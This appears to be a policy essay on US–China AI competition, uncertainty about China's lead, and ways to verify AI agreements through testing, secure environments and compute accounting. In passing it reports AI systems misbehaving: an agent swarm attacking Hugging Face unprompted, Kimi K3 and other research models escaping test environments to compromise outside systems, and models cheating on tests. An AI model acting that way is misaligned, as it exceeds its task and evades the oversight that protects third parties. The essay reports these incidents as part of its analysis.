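Emery-Xu and colleagues give three other cases. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race with its rivals. The public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 pushed the United States to speed up its own satellite programme. Many states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted a treaty instead of racing. Each case fits the model's prediction, but the researchers chose one for each combination of openness and gap, so the cases illustrate the theory without testing it.

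### The German bomb that did not exist

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and Germany still had leading physicists when the war began. The Allies reasonably feared a German bomb, and that fear helped persuade the United States to build its own through the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion. But Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt production on an industrial scale.

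The Allies learned how far Germany's atomic bomb project had progressed only by sending investigators into Europe. The Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists, followed the advancing armies and found the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg in November 1944. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one.

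By then the United States had built its main plants, and the project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The Americans tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany's surrender.

This case comes closest to the trade-off between safety and speed. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but Emery-Xu and colleagues report that some worry remained until the test. They argue that uncertainty about Germany's progress was part of the reason the government put development first. They also quote Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail. (Their paper says he wrote this to President Roosevelt, but the remark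 dates from 1947, two years after Roosevelt died.)

A decision based on a false fear can still be defensible. If American officials had put the chance of a German atomic bomb at only 10%, they might have been right to start the Manhattan Project. It is harder to explain why they did not reconsider it in late 1944, when their original reason had largely disappeared. By then the war with Japan had given them another reason to continue, and the bomb was nearly ready.

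### Why an AI gap is harder to correct

Satellites could settle the missile question because it was largely a matter of counting. Early Soviet missiles needed large launch sites with road or rail connections, which showed up in photographs. A photograph of a data centre, however, does not show the model inside it.

There is also much less time to correct a mistaken estimate of a rival's AI. About four years passed between the Air Force's fears of 1957 and the estimate of September 1961, but missiles took years to build, so the correction was still useful. AI developers may release several generations of models in that time, and an accurate estimate of a rival's best system last year may be of little use in judging the one it is training now.

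Anyone can test an open-weight AI model and publish the results, whereas in the 1950s Eisenhower had to keep his best evidence secret. Such tests can quickly expose an exaggerated claim, at least about a released model.

Corona could show that large missile fields did not exist, because its cameras could search the places where such fields would have to be. No comparable search is possible for a trained model. At 8 bits per parameter, a 2-trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive.

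## Making policy on an uncertain estimate

Governments have to decide how to respond to a rival's AI before they know how good it is. In the autumn of 2026, American politicians and AI companies argued over whether to slow AI development, and much of the argument depended on how far ahead of China the United States was.

### Slowing down by no more than the lead

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the head of Anthropic, framed the debate by proposing that developers improve their models more slowly, without halting, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's first reason was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and progress had been much faster since about the summer. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to and the attack was unrelated to their task. He worried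 that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

His plan has three steps. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies agree on limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

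The second step depends on an estimate of China's AI capabilities. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects that did not slow down would pull ahead.

Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is equally likely to be anywhere from three to nine months, with an average of six. If American developers reach each level of capability six months later than they otherwise would, they have a one in two chance of losing the lead. The chance is one in six for a four-month delay and five in six for an eight-month delay.

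David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI czar, said in June 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that Chinese models were potentially only three to six months behind. A six-month slowdown would be no longer than the lead if Sacks was right, but longer than almost any lead in Khanna's range.

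Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, which he writes could greatly reduce the risk. A US lead of three to nine months can't provide a year's delay unless the lead grows or China slows down too. A partial slowdown doesn't solve this. At half speed, American developers would lose half a month of lead every month, so a six-month lead would last a year, but they would have delayed the technology by only six months.

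Amodei therefore also wants to widen the lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists his proposals, which include restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stopping smuggling and remote access to data centres, and protecting model weights from theft. Amodei thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years, but he expects the danger within one year.

The gap is also uncertain on the American side. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred pacing to a pause.

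### The case for the largest possible lead

Critics of a slowdown point out that outsiders have tested only what Chinese developers released. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China quite possibly has very good systems that it keeps private, and that it is "arrogant and foolish" to assume American ones must be better.

A follower can also catch up quickly, and theft could shorten the process to almost nothing. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, warns that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models, steal their weights or copy research secrets. He adds that the leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state. (Parrack himself favours slowing down, partly to give them time to do so.)

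A month of lead may also be worth more than it used to be. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi guessed that Moonshot's model was about six months behind, and at least four. He thought the gap was fewer months than before, but added that "the months are denser now". If AI speeds up AI research, a country that is three months ahead could soon be much further ahead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks as saying that "every month counts". If so, Amodei's condition concedes too much, because it treats the whole lead as time that the United States can give up without harm.

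People can hold this position even if they think the lead is large. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially", in a clip played on a Brookings podcast. But he also said that if China led, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Someone who believes that will want to avoid even a small chance of losing the lead.

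### How far ahead is far enough

On a trip to Washington, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, heard from several people that the United States should tighten export controls so that it could get further ahead and then feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

In her essay on the dispute, Qian argues that no lead over China will ever feel sufficient, because the fear does not come from measurements. Tests have shown China lagging throughout the past year, but she says people still worry because they mistake stated ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capability.

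She takes three of those resources in turn:

- **Talent.** Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, and DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power cannot replace missing chips.
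- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Gains also come increasingly from post-training, which needs specialised data that China's suppliers have only begun to produce.

Qian is persuasive about the period that matters here, a slowdown of a few months, because none of these resources is likely to change the balance that quickly. Her talent figure is less reassuring over a longer period, because it tracks people who had already moved to the United States, while 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of the top researchers educated in China are staying in China.

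Her answer to Stamos is weaker, because the tests she relies on cover only released models. But her question about the size of the lead is still valid. If the people who demand a bigger lead first won't say how big it must be, no test result could satisfy them.

### The view from China

Chinese critics see Amodei's plan as a way to contain China. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying this, but the plan does combine restraint at home with measures to hold China back. In another passage that Qian quotes, Amodei says democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible".

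Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) that the last three American administrations have all treated China as their main competitor in AI, and have moved from restricting individual companies to contesting the whole market. She also thinks talk of a Chinese threat helps Americans win domestic arguments. In a dispute over a data centre in Utah, for example, someone linked the local opponents to China, an allegation later conceded to be without evidence.

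Chinese commentators often say that American pressure makes China more self-reliant. Cai thinks it can, but not automatically. She expects higher costs at first, then a push to replace foreign products, and a leap in capability only after a long process, if at all. If Chinese companies merely duplicate each other's work, the pressure could make the gap permanent. She acknowledges that Chinese models trail, and notes that Kimi K3's own technical report says the same.

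The New Indian Express applies a model of a two-country race to Amodei's plan. In that model, a country that is behind stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. The newspaper counted three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

### Hidden models and the speed of catch-up

People who accept the same test results can still disagree about what a slowdown would do, because they assume different things about hidden models and about how much China relies on American progress.

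ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch AI's average lag of seven months. It adds two months, the writer's personal estimate, because American companies often keep their best models internal for a while, whereas some evidence suggests that Chinese companies rush theirs out. Stamos fears the opposite, that unreleased Chinese models make the American lead shorter.

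The ChinaTalk writer also argues that China would slow down if the United States did. Chinese developers save money and effort by distilling American models, copying proven methods and buying training data months later at a much lower price. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, calculated that the leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about half. If American models come out later, Chinese developers have less to learn from in the meantime.

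The next table shows how much these assumptions matter. It shifts the illustrative lead of three to nine months by two months in either direction to account for hidden models, and gives the chance that a six-month American slowdown would erase the lead.

| Hidden models | China keeps its pace | China loses 1.5 months | China loses 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's shorten the lead to 1–7 months | 83% | 58% | 33% |
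| No effect, 3–9 months | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| America's lengthen the lead to 5–11 months | 17% | 0% | 0% |

The same measured lag is therefore consistent with a slowdown that is almost certainly too long and with one that is entirely safe. Testing more released models would narrow the starting range but would not show which row or column is right.

The evidence that an American slowdown would also slow China is weak. IFP had few experiments to calibrate its estimate, and ChinaTalk notes that other estimates vary widely. New safeguards may also change the effect of a slowdown. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that they have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If they work, the American lead should grow, but a slowdown would then hold China back less because Chinese developers would already be learning less from American models.

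Parrack thinks the United States could tolerate misjudging this, because its real advantage is in computing power, of which it has about nine times as much as China. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American laboratory could match the Chinese laboratory's research compute with less than a third of its own and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers.

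Parrack's fallback also rests on an uncertain estimate. If 9:1 is the middle estimate and China's stock of chips is as uncertain as ChinaTalk found in April, the ratio could be between about 5:1 and 14:1. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power while the United States could not, or if export controls failed. A large stock of chips helps only if there is still time to use it.

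### How politicians used earlier estimates

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 provoked the strongest reaction so far. Many people mistook the training cost of its earlier V3 model for the full cost of matching the best American models. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, the largest such loss in US stock market history. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", and many commentators concluded that China had caught up. Almost two years later, as 80,000 Hours points out, Chinese models were still about six months behind.

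R1 was good evidence that China had one very capable developer, but poor evidence that China was level with the United States. Amodei drew roughly this conclusion soon afterwards, telling ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier and that one Chinese company had now joined them. For more than a year, Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably the strongest Chinese developer, so he was less surprised than most investors.

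He also said the release made export controls "even more existentially important" than a week earlier. Others have drawn the opposite lesson from Chinese successes. After Kimi K3 came out, analysts cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* said it underscored the limits of the controls, and Cai told Guancha.cn that chip restrictions had failed to keep Chinese models from approaching the frontier.

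A six-month lag cannot settle this dispute, because it doesn't show what the lag would have been without the controls. The controls have worked well if it would have been two months, but have backfired slightly if it would have been seven. IFP's 13-month figure doesn't show this either, because it estimates the lag without distillation but with the controls still in place. Both sides could make their claims easier to test by saying in advance what lag would change their minds.

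The reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 followed a similar course. Moonshot claimed that the model was comparable to the best American ones, such as Claude Fable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). A Bloomberg columnist, cited by Semafor, called China's advances a potential "gift" to American AI companies, which could use them to argue against regulation. A week later Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* called the model "kind of 'meh'". K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, as Zvi noted, so anyone who had extended that line would have had little reason to change their estimate.

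Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then cited the joint assessment by CAISI and UK AISI, just as he had used CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025 to declare American dominance. Sacks backed him, and is quoted in InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) as saying that the panic over Kimi had to end, that American models were still ahead, and that the gap was even bigger if you counted what was still in the laboratories.

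The assessment supported the claim of an American lead in hacking. But it was preliminary and covered only cyber abilities, so it could not establish an overall lead. It also included no results for the unreleased models that Sacks mentioned.

Sacks went on to credit Trump's light regulation for the American lead. In June he had warned that the lead was so short that every month counted, and in July he said there was no reason to panic, but both times he was arguing against measures that would slow American companies. His statements are weak evidence of the size of the lead, because he drew the same conclusion whether he described it as short or comfortable.

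### Pressure on the assessors

CAISI, which belongs to Lutnick's department, had three leaders between April and July 2026. According to Khanna's letter of August 13, the administration ousted Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher, four days after he took over. Many people believed it did so because of its hostility towards his former employer, Anthropic. Chris Fall then led CAISI for three months and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent agency, took over temporarily.

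Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing part of its findings. Under the administration's own AI plan, CAISI was supposed to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cited reports that CAISI had left this subject out of its latest evaluations. He asked Lutnick to say by September 1 why it was left out, whether CAISI would test for it in future, and why CAISI had reportedly been blocked from publishing assessments of models.

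Khanna belongs to the opposition, and his letter relies largely on press reports. He writes on the first page that Fall "resigned" but later includes Fall among the leaders whom the White House reportedly ousted. The words "as appropriate" gave CAISI some freedom not to publish. The missing results concern the political content of Chinese models' answers, not the models' capabilities. CAISI published capability results for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and Khanna does not allege that anyone altered them.

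The main risk is selective publication. Suppose an office carries out 20 assessments, and the results of ten please the government while the other ten do not. If the office publishes all of the first ten but only five of the others, two-thirds of the published results will please the government, even if all are accurate. The office can guard against this by announcing in advance which models and subjects it will test, and by giving a reason whenever it withholds a result.

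Frequent changes of leadership can damage the evaluations even without any interference. A trend in the lag is meaningful only if the tests stay comparable from one evaluation to the next, and a new director may have other priorities or may leave before an evaluation is finished.

### The cost of each mistake

The two kinds of error lead to different decisions, and a government can reverse some of these more easily than others.

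| Error | Likely decision | Harm | Can the government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It overestimates the rival | It refuses to slow down, or developers cut tests short | A serious accident becomes more likely | It can require better tests next time, but cannot undo an accident |
| It overestimates the rival | It tightens export controls in a panic | Companies lose sales, and the rival's industry finds other suppliers | It can lift the controls, but the customers may not come back |
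| It underestimates the rival | It slows development for longer than the lead allows | The rival gets dangerous or valuable abilities first | Probably, if it has more computing power and acts early; perhaps not if the rival's AI is already speeding up research |
| It underestimates the rival | It puts off work on cyber defence | Attackers find weak systems | It can repair the systems, but cannot recover stolen secrets |

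Since each error can do permanent harm, a government can't simply choose the cautious side. But it can work out how long to slow down if it is willing to say how much worse one mistake is than the other. Let *a* be the harm from each month of slowdown beyond the lead, and *b* the harm from each month by which the slowdown falls short of the lead, because developers then give up safety work they could have afforded. If *p* is the chance that the slowdown has already used up the lead, another month is worthwhile until

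p × a = (1 − p) × b, which gives p = b / (a + b)

With the illustrative lead of three to nine months, this gives:

| How much worse it is to slow down too long | Acceptable chance of using up the lead | Best length of slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 6 months |
| Three times as bad | 25% | 4.5 months |
| Nine times as bad | 10% | 3.6 months |

Even a government that considers slowing down for too long nine times as bad as slowing down too briefly would accept a slowdown of more than three months. Rejecting a slowdown altogether requires another reason. For example, hidden Chinese models might reduce the true lead to almost nothing, every month of lead might be valuable even while the United States stays ahead, or developers might not use the extra time to make AI safer. Stamos's warning supports the first reason, and Sacks's remark that every month counts supports the second.

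### Measures that hold up either way

Some measures are worth taking whether the rival is stronger or weaker than the estimate, and defensive cyber work is the clearest example. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Repairing vulnerable software protects against Chinese and American models, including those well behind the frontier, and against criminals who use them. The researcher cited in Khanna's letter says Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet, although it had done much worse than American models in the hacking tests.

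Protecting laboratories from theft is also useful in both cases, because theft can erase a nine-month lead as easily as a three-month one. Safety rules that slow development only slightly are useful in both cases as well, and Amodei's first step, putting outside evaluators inside each company, is probably one of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the total effect of concrete safety demands on the race at perhaps 1 to 2%. This is a rough guess, but even a figure several times higher would be small compared with the uncertainty about the lead.

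A long slowdown by one country alone could be harmless or disastrous, depending on its true lead. Skipping safety tests to stay ahead makes sense only if the rival really is close. The same is true of emergency export controls that officials justify by saying China is about to catch up.

A government that wants to take such a measure anyway can limit the damage by testing often and saying how confident it is. An estimate that "released Chinese models are probably four to eight months behind, and we have low confidence about unreleased ones" is much more useful to a minister than "China is six months behind".

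It can also decide in advance which results would make it change course. Suppose it measures a lead of six months and lets its developers work at half speed. It tests the rival's models every two months and needs two more months to act on the results, so it could lose two months of lead before it returned to full speed. If its measurements can be wrong by a month and a half, it should return to full speed when the measured lead falls to three and a half months. That allows about five months at half speed. If it tested monthly and acted within a month, it could safely continue for about seven. Keeping a two-month reserve against hidden models would shorten these periods to one month and three months.

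A trigger can also work in the other direction. The government could promise to extend the slowdown if the rival's next two major models fell further behind. Officials would then have to say how large a lead is sufficient before they saw the results, and nobody Qian asked in Washington could say.

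## What agreed verification could add

A government might slow its developers because it believes it has a six-month lead over a rival. It could check that belief much better if the rival gave the government's experts access, but the rival may refuse even if it has no secret model.

### Why states refuse inspection

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspection thorough enough to detect cheating may also reveal enough to help an attacker. They use this to explain why states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though doing so would save both sides money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but they find this incomplete because a state could remove that fear by admitting inspectors.

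In their model, an agreement has to meet two requirements. The first is that monitoring must make cheating unattractive. If future losses count as much as present ones, this requires

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the cheating country loses if the agreement collapses, G is the gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of the attempt.

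The faster a state can cheat, the larger the share of attempts monitors need to detect. Suppose S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. Monitors then need to detect at least 16% of attempts if λ is 5%, 44% if it is 10%, and 76% if it is 15%.

The second requirement limits how much monitoring an agreement can allow. If monitoring that detects more than 60% of attempts would give the inspecting country a tempting chance to attack, an agreement is possible in the first two cases but not in the third.

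Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, who wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had concealed the programmes. That office also protected Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

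Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". A country that refuses inspection of its AI models could likewise be hiding weakness, so a refusal does not prove that it has a powerful secret model.

States have reached agreements when they could see enough from outside or could limit what inspectors saw. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspections, because spies and newspapers could easily spot a battleship under construction. In talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of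 the banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Both sides came to see the risk as small and signed the treaty in 1987.

Other scholars blame domestic politics for most failures of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic sceptics object because any inspection their own country could safely accept would be too weak to catch the other side cheating. Their cases support this, but were chosen to cover different periods and weapons, so they cannot show how often this problem, rather than another, prevents an agreement.

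### What an AI inspection would give away

AI is a hard case for verification by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. They argue that capabilities that are small, quick to produce or similar to civilian products need closer inspection, and so they expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a related dilemma in *Dual Use Deception*, in which states may want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. An AI model that repairs a company's software may also find flaws in a rival's power grid.

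A tester who receives the weights has the whole model. One who watches a training run may learn methods that a rival can copy, and one who sees a successful hacking test may learn about an unfixed software flaw. Testing can also expose the tester's secrets, since the test tasks can show which attacks the tester's government worries about most.

Private ownership may reduce the problem. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous at sites that civilian companies own in countries where much is already public. Private companies run most leading AI laboratories in both countries, but the Chinese state controls the press and publishes less about data centres.

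The table lists the main forms of cooperation, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Method | What it can prove | What it exposes | How a developer or state could cheat | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published test report | What the developer says it found | Whatever the developer chooses | Leave out results or test another version | Common |
| Cryptographic commitment | That a file or report has not changed since a given date | Almost nothing until the developer opens it | Commit to a weaker model | The technique exists |
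| Trusted foreign evaluator | That the model supplied can do certain tasks | The model's answers, and often the tester's tasks | Supply a weaker version | In use between allies |
| Secure test environment | How a particular file scored on agreed tests | The score | Submit a weaker model or tamper with the hardware | Parts exist; use between rivals is a proposal |
| Embedded evaluators | What the company is building, including unreleased models | Plans, methods and results | Hide a project from them | Anthropic has committed to it |
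| Chip and data-centre declarations, with monitoring | How much computing took place, and for what | The size and use of each site | Omit a site or falsify records | Proposed |
| On-site inspection | That chips and monitoring devices match the declaration | Layout, equipment and security | Move the work to another site | Established for nuclear plants; proposed for AI |

### Reports and commitments

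Most of the public evidence about unreleased models comes from their developers. The security researcher Thorsten Holz objects to this in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that research models broke out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting it, but says nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

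A victim might notice a break-in without the developer's help, but would see only its own network, not the test that went wrong or the model behind it. Even an American regulator reading an American company's report is no better able to repeat the experiment than a Chinese regulator, unless the company grants access.

A cryptographic commitment can make such a report easier to check later. The developer can publish a hash of the weights alongside the test results. If an evaluator gets access to the weights six months later, a matching hash will confirm that the file is the same, and the evaluator can then repeat the tests. However, the hash cannot show that the developer had no better model when it published the results.

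### The British tests of Mythos Preview

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April and May 2026, while Anthropic was withholding the model from general release. Cyber tests need a running model and a lot of computing power, but the tester does not need to hold the weights. AISI found Mythos very capable, though it did not complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems.

AISI's findings are better evidence than Anthropic's own scores, because AISI chose the tests and could compare Mythos with other models it had tested the same way. AISI has also published findings that American companies might not welcome, such as its reports that models cheated and that China is only a short time behind in cyber capabilities.

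A third country, such as India or Brazil, can therefore rely heavily on AISI's finding that Mythos has dangerous cyber capabilities. It should rely less on the limits AISI found, since Mythos was still improving when its token budget ran out. The results also don't cover Mythos's abilities in other fields, and Anthropic may have improved the model since.

AISI also depends on companies for access to the models it tests, because British law does not oblige American developers to provide them. Because it might lose that access, AISI has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, though there is no sign that this changed its findings on Mythos. The American and British institutes have also run joint tests before a model's release, according to NIST. Involving a second government makes mistakes less likely, but others can still object that the two countries are close allies.

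Besides asking for a copy of the report, a third country could send AISI its own tasks, such as attacks on the software its hospitals use, and receive only the scores. It would still have to trust AISI to run the tests honestly, but it would no longer depend on AISI's choice of tests. However, AISI and the developer would learn which systems the country was worried about.

### China's counterpart

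The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. That June, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that its main job was to represent China in international discussions. It did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. It is a network of existing institutions, and its listed address and phone number belong to Tsinghua University in Beijing.

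Some of its members do test models. Singer and colleagues name the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their tests range from checking for answers that could harm China's image to checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

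In 2025, China therefore had people who could test a frontier model, but no single body had shown that it could get an unreleased model from a Chinese company, test it independently and publish the result. It was also unclear how CnAISDA was connected to the government, so a foreign government could not know whether CnAISDA's statements were official. Neither the September 2026 agreement with the United States nor the later public statements about it appear to give CnAISDA a testing role.

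### Testing a model without showing it

Two countries that do not trust each other's evaluators could use a secure environment, which works much like the missile sensor. Both sides first read and approve a test program. The developer then loads encrypted weights, and the tester loads encrypted tasks. The chip decrypts both in protected memory that neither side can read, runs the program, and releases only the score and a signed statement of which program and files it used.

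Limits on the output protect large secrets better than small ones. A 2-terabyte model file contains about 16 trillion bits. If the environment releases reports of 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, a dishonest tester would need about 2 billion of them to smuggle out the whole model, but a single report could be enough to describe an unknown software flaw. Releasing only a score from 0 to 100 is much safer because it carries fewer than seven bits, but then the tester can't see how the model succeeded or whether it cheated.

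Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, report that some of the chip features needed for verification are already common. They consider untrusted suppliers a severe problem, since a Chinese developer might fear that an American chip would secretly copy its weights, and vice versa. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data its owner does not want to hand over. This shows American interest in such methods, but rival governments do not appear to have used them on each other's frontier models.

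A secure environment also cannot stop a developer from submitting its second-best model. Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei proposed and Anthropic agreed to admit, are more likely to notice this because they see what the developer's employees see. They could also investigate the kind of accident Holz describes while the records still exist. But they would learn so much about the company's methods that it is hard to imagine Anthropic admitting a Chinese official, or DeepSeek an American one. Their reports could still help foreigners if the evaluators were independent and free to publish.

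### Accounting for the chips

Baker and colleagues approach the problem of hidden models through computing power. Their working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, draws on 18 expert interviews and covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A country being checked would declare what it did with its chips, and the other side would verify four claims:

- The declared models and their outputs really came from the declared training and use.
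- The test results for those models are correct.
- The declared activities account for all the computing at known data centres.
- There are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

Together, these claims would give outsiders much of the information that a test score leaves out, because a strong unreleased model would have to appear somewhere in the accounts.

Baker and colleagues propose six ways to check a country's declarations about its AI work. Security features inside the chips could record the chips' work, devices on the network could intercept data passing between them, and sensors could measure power use. The other three are protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. The hardware methods would analyse the data confidentially, so that inspectors could learn whether a declaration was true without seeing the model.

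In a power-based check, inspectors use a site's electricity consumption to estimate how much computing it has done, then compare that estimate with the declared work. They can also repeat parts of a declared training run on trusted chips to see whether they get the same result.

The margin of error matters more as sites grow. A site with 10,000 H100-class chips can do about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, as calculated earlier. If the inspectors' estimate can be wrong by 10%, the operator could conceal about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly what DeepSeek needed to train V3. With the same error at a site with 100,000 chips, the operator could conceal ten times as many, which is more than the largest released Chinese models are thought to have used.

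A state that cheats will usually choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors would detect false training records or test results 90% of the time, unexplained computing at a known site 70% of the time and a hidden data centre 30% of the time. A state that knows this will build a hidden data centre, so the whole system has only a 30% chance of catching it.

Several independent checks would help. If each of six methods had a 30% chance of exposing the hidden site, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. But a state that keeps its staff loyal may defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and foreign spies together. If those three count as one method, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 76%.

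Baker and colleagues think the staff-based methods could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. They expect that states could get around the hardware methods until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. The methods also don't necessarily cover smaller projects, such as a security ministry further training a downloaded model in hacking.

On-site inspectors would have to install and examine the monitoring devices, count the chips and check that nobody had tampered with the seals. In the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted extensive monitoring at reactors and centrifuge plants but none at military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman think leaving out the bases was reasonable, because access to them could have helped the United States choose targets. A similar AI agreement might cover commercial data centres and leave out military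 ones. It would account for most of a country's chips but could miss a secret state system running on the rest.

### The American and Chinese dialogue

The two governments have not agreed to anything close to this. Their first official AI talks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Beijing naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". The two countries did agree that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The new Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

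In September 2026, the United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue is for exchanging "views on risks and benefits", according to the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The quoted passages do not provide for testing each other's models or exchanging test results.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went slightly further on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. They would share methods rather than scores, and this was his expectation, not an agreed text. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still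 did not cover who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, whose account Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the leaders agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese version, in which Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither account mentions a way for either side to check the other's compliance. Checking whether a human approves each strike would require access to military command systems, where inspection is especially risky.

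It is unclear whether the dialogue held its own session in November. The two leaders were next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

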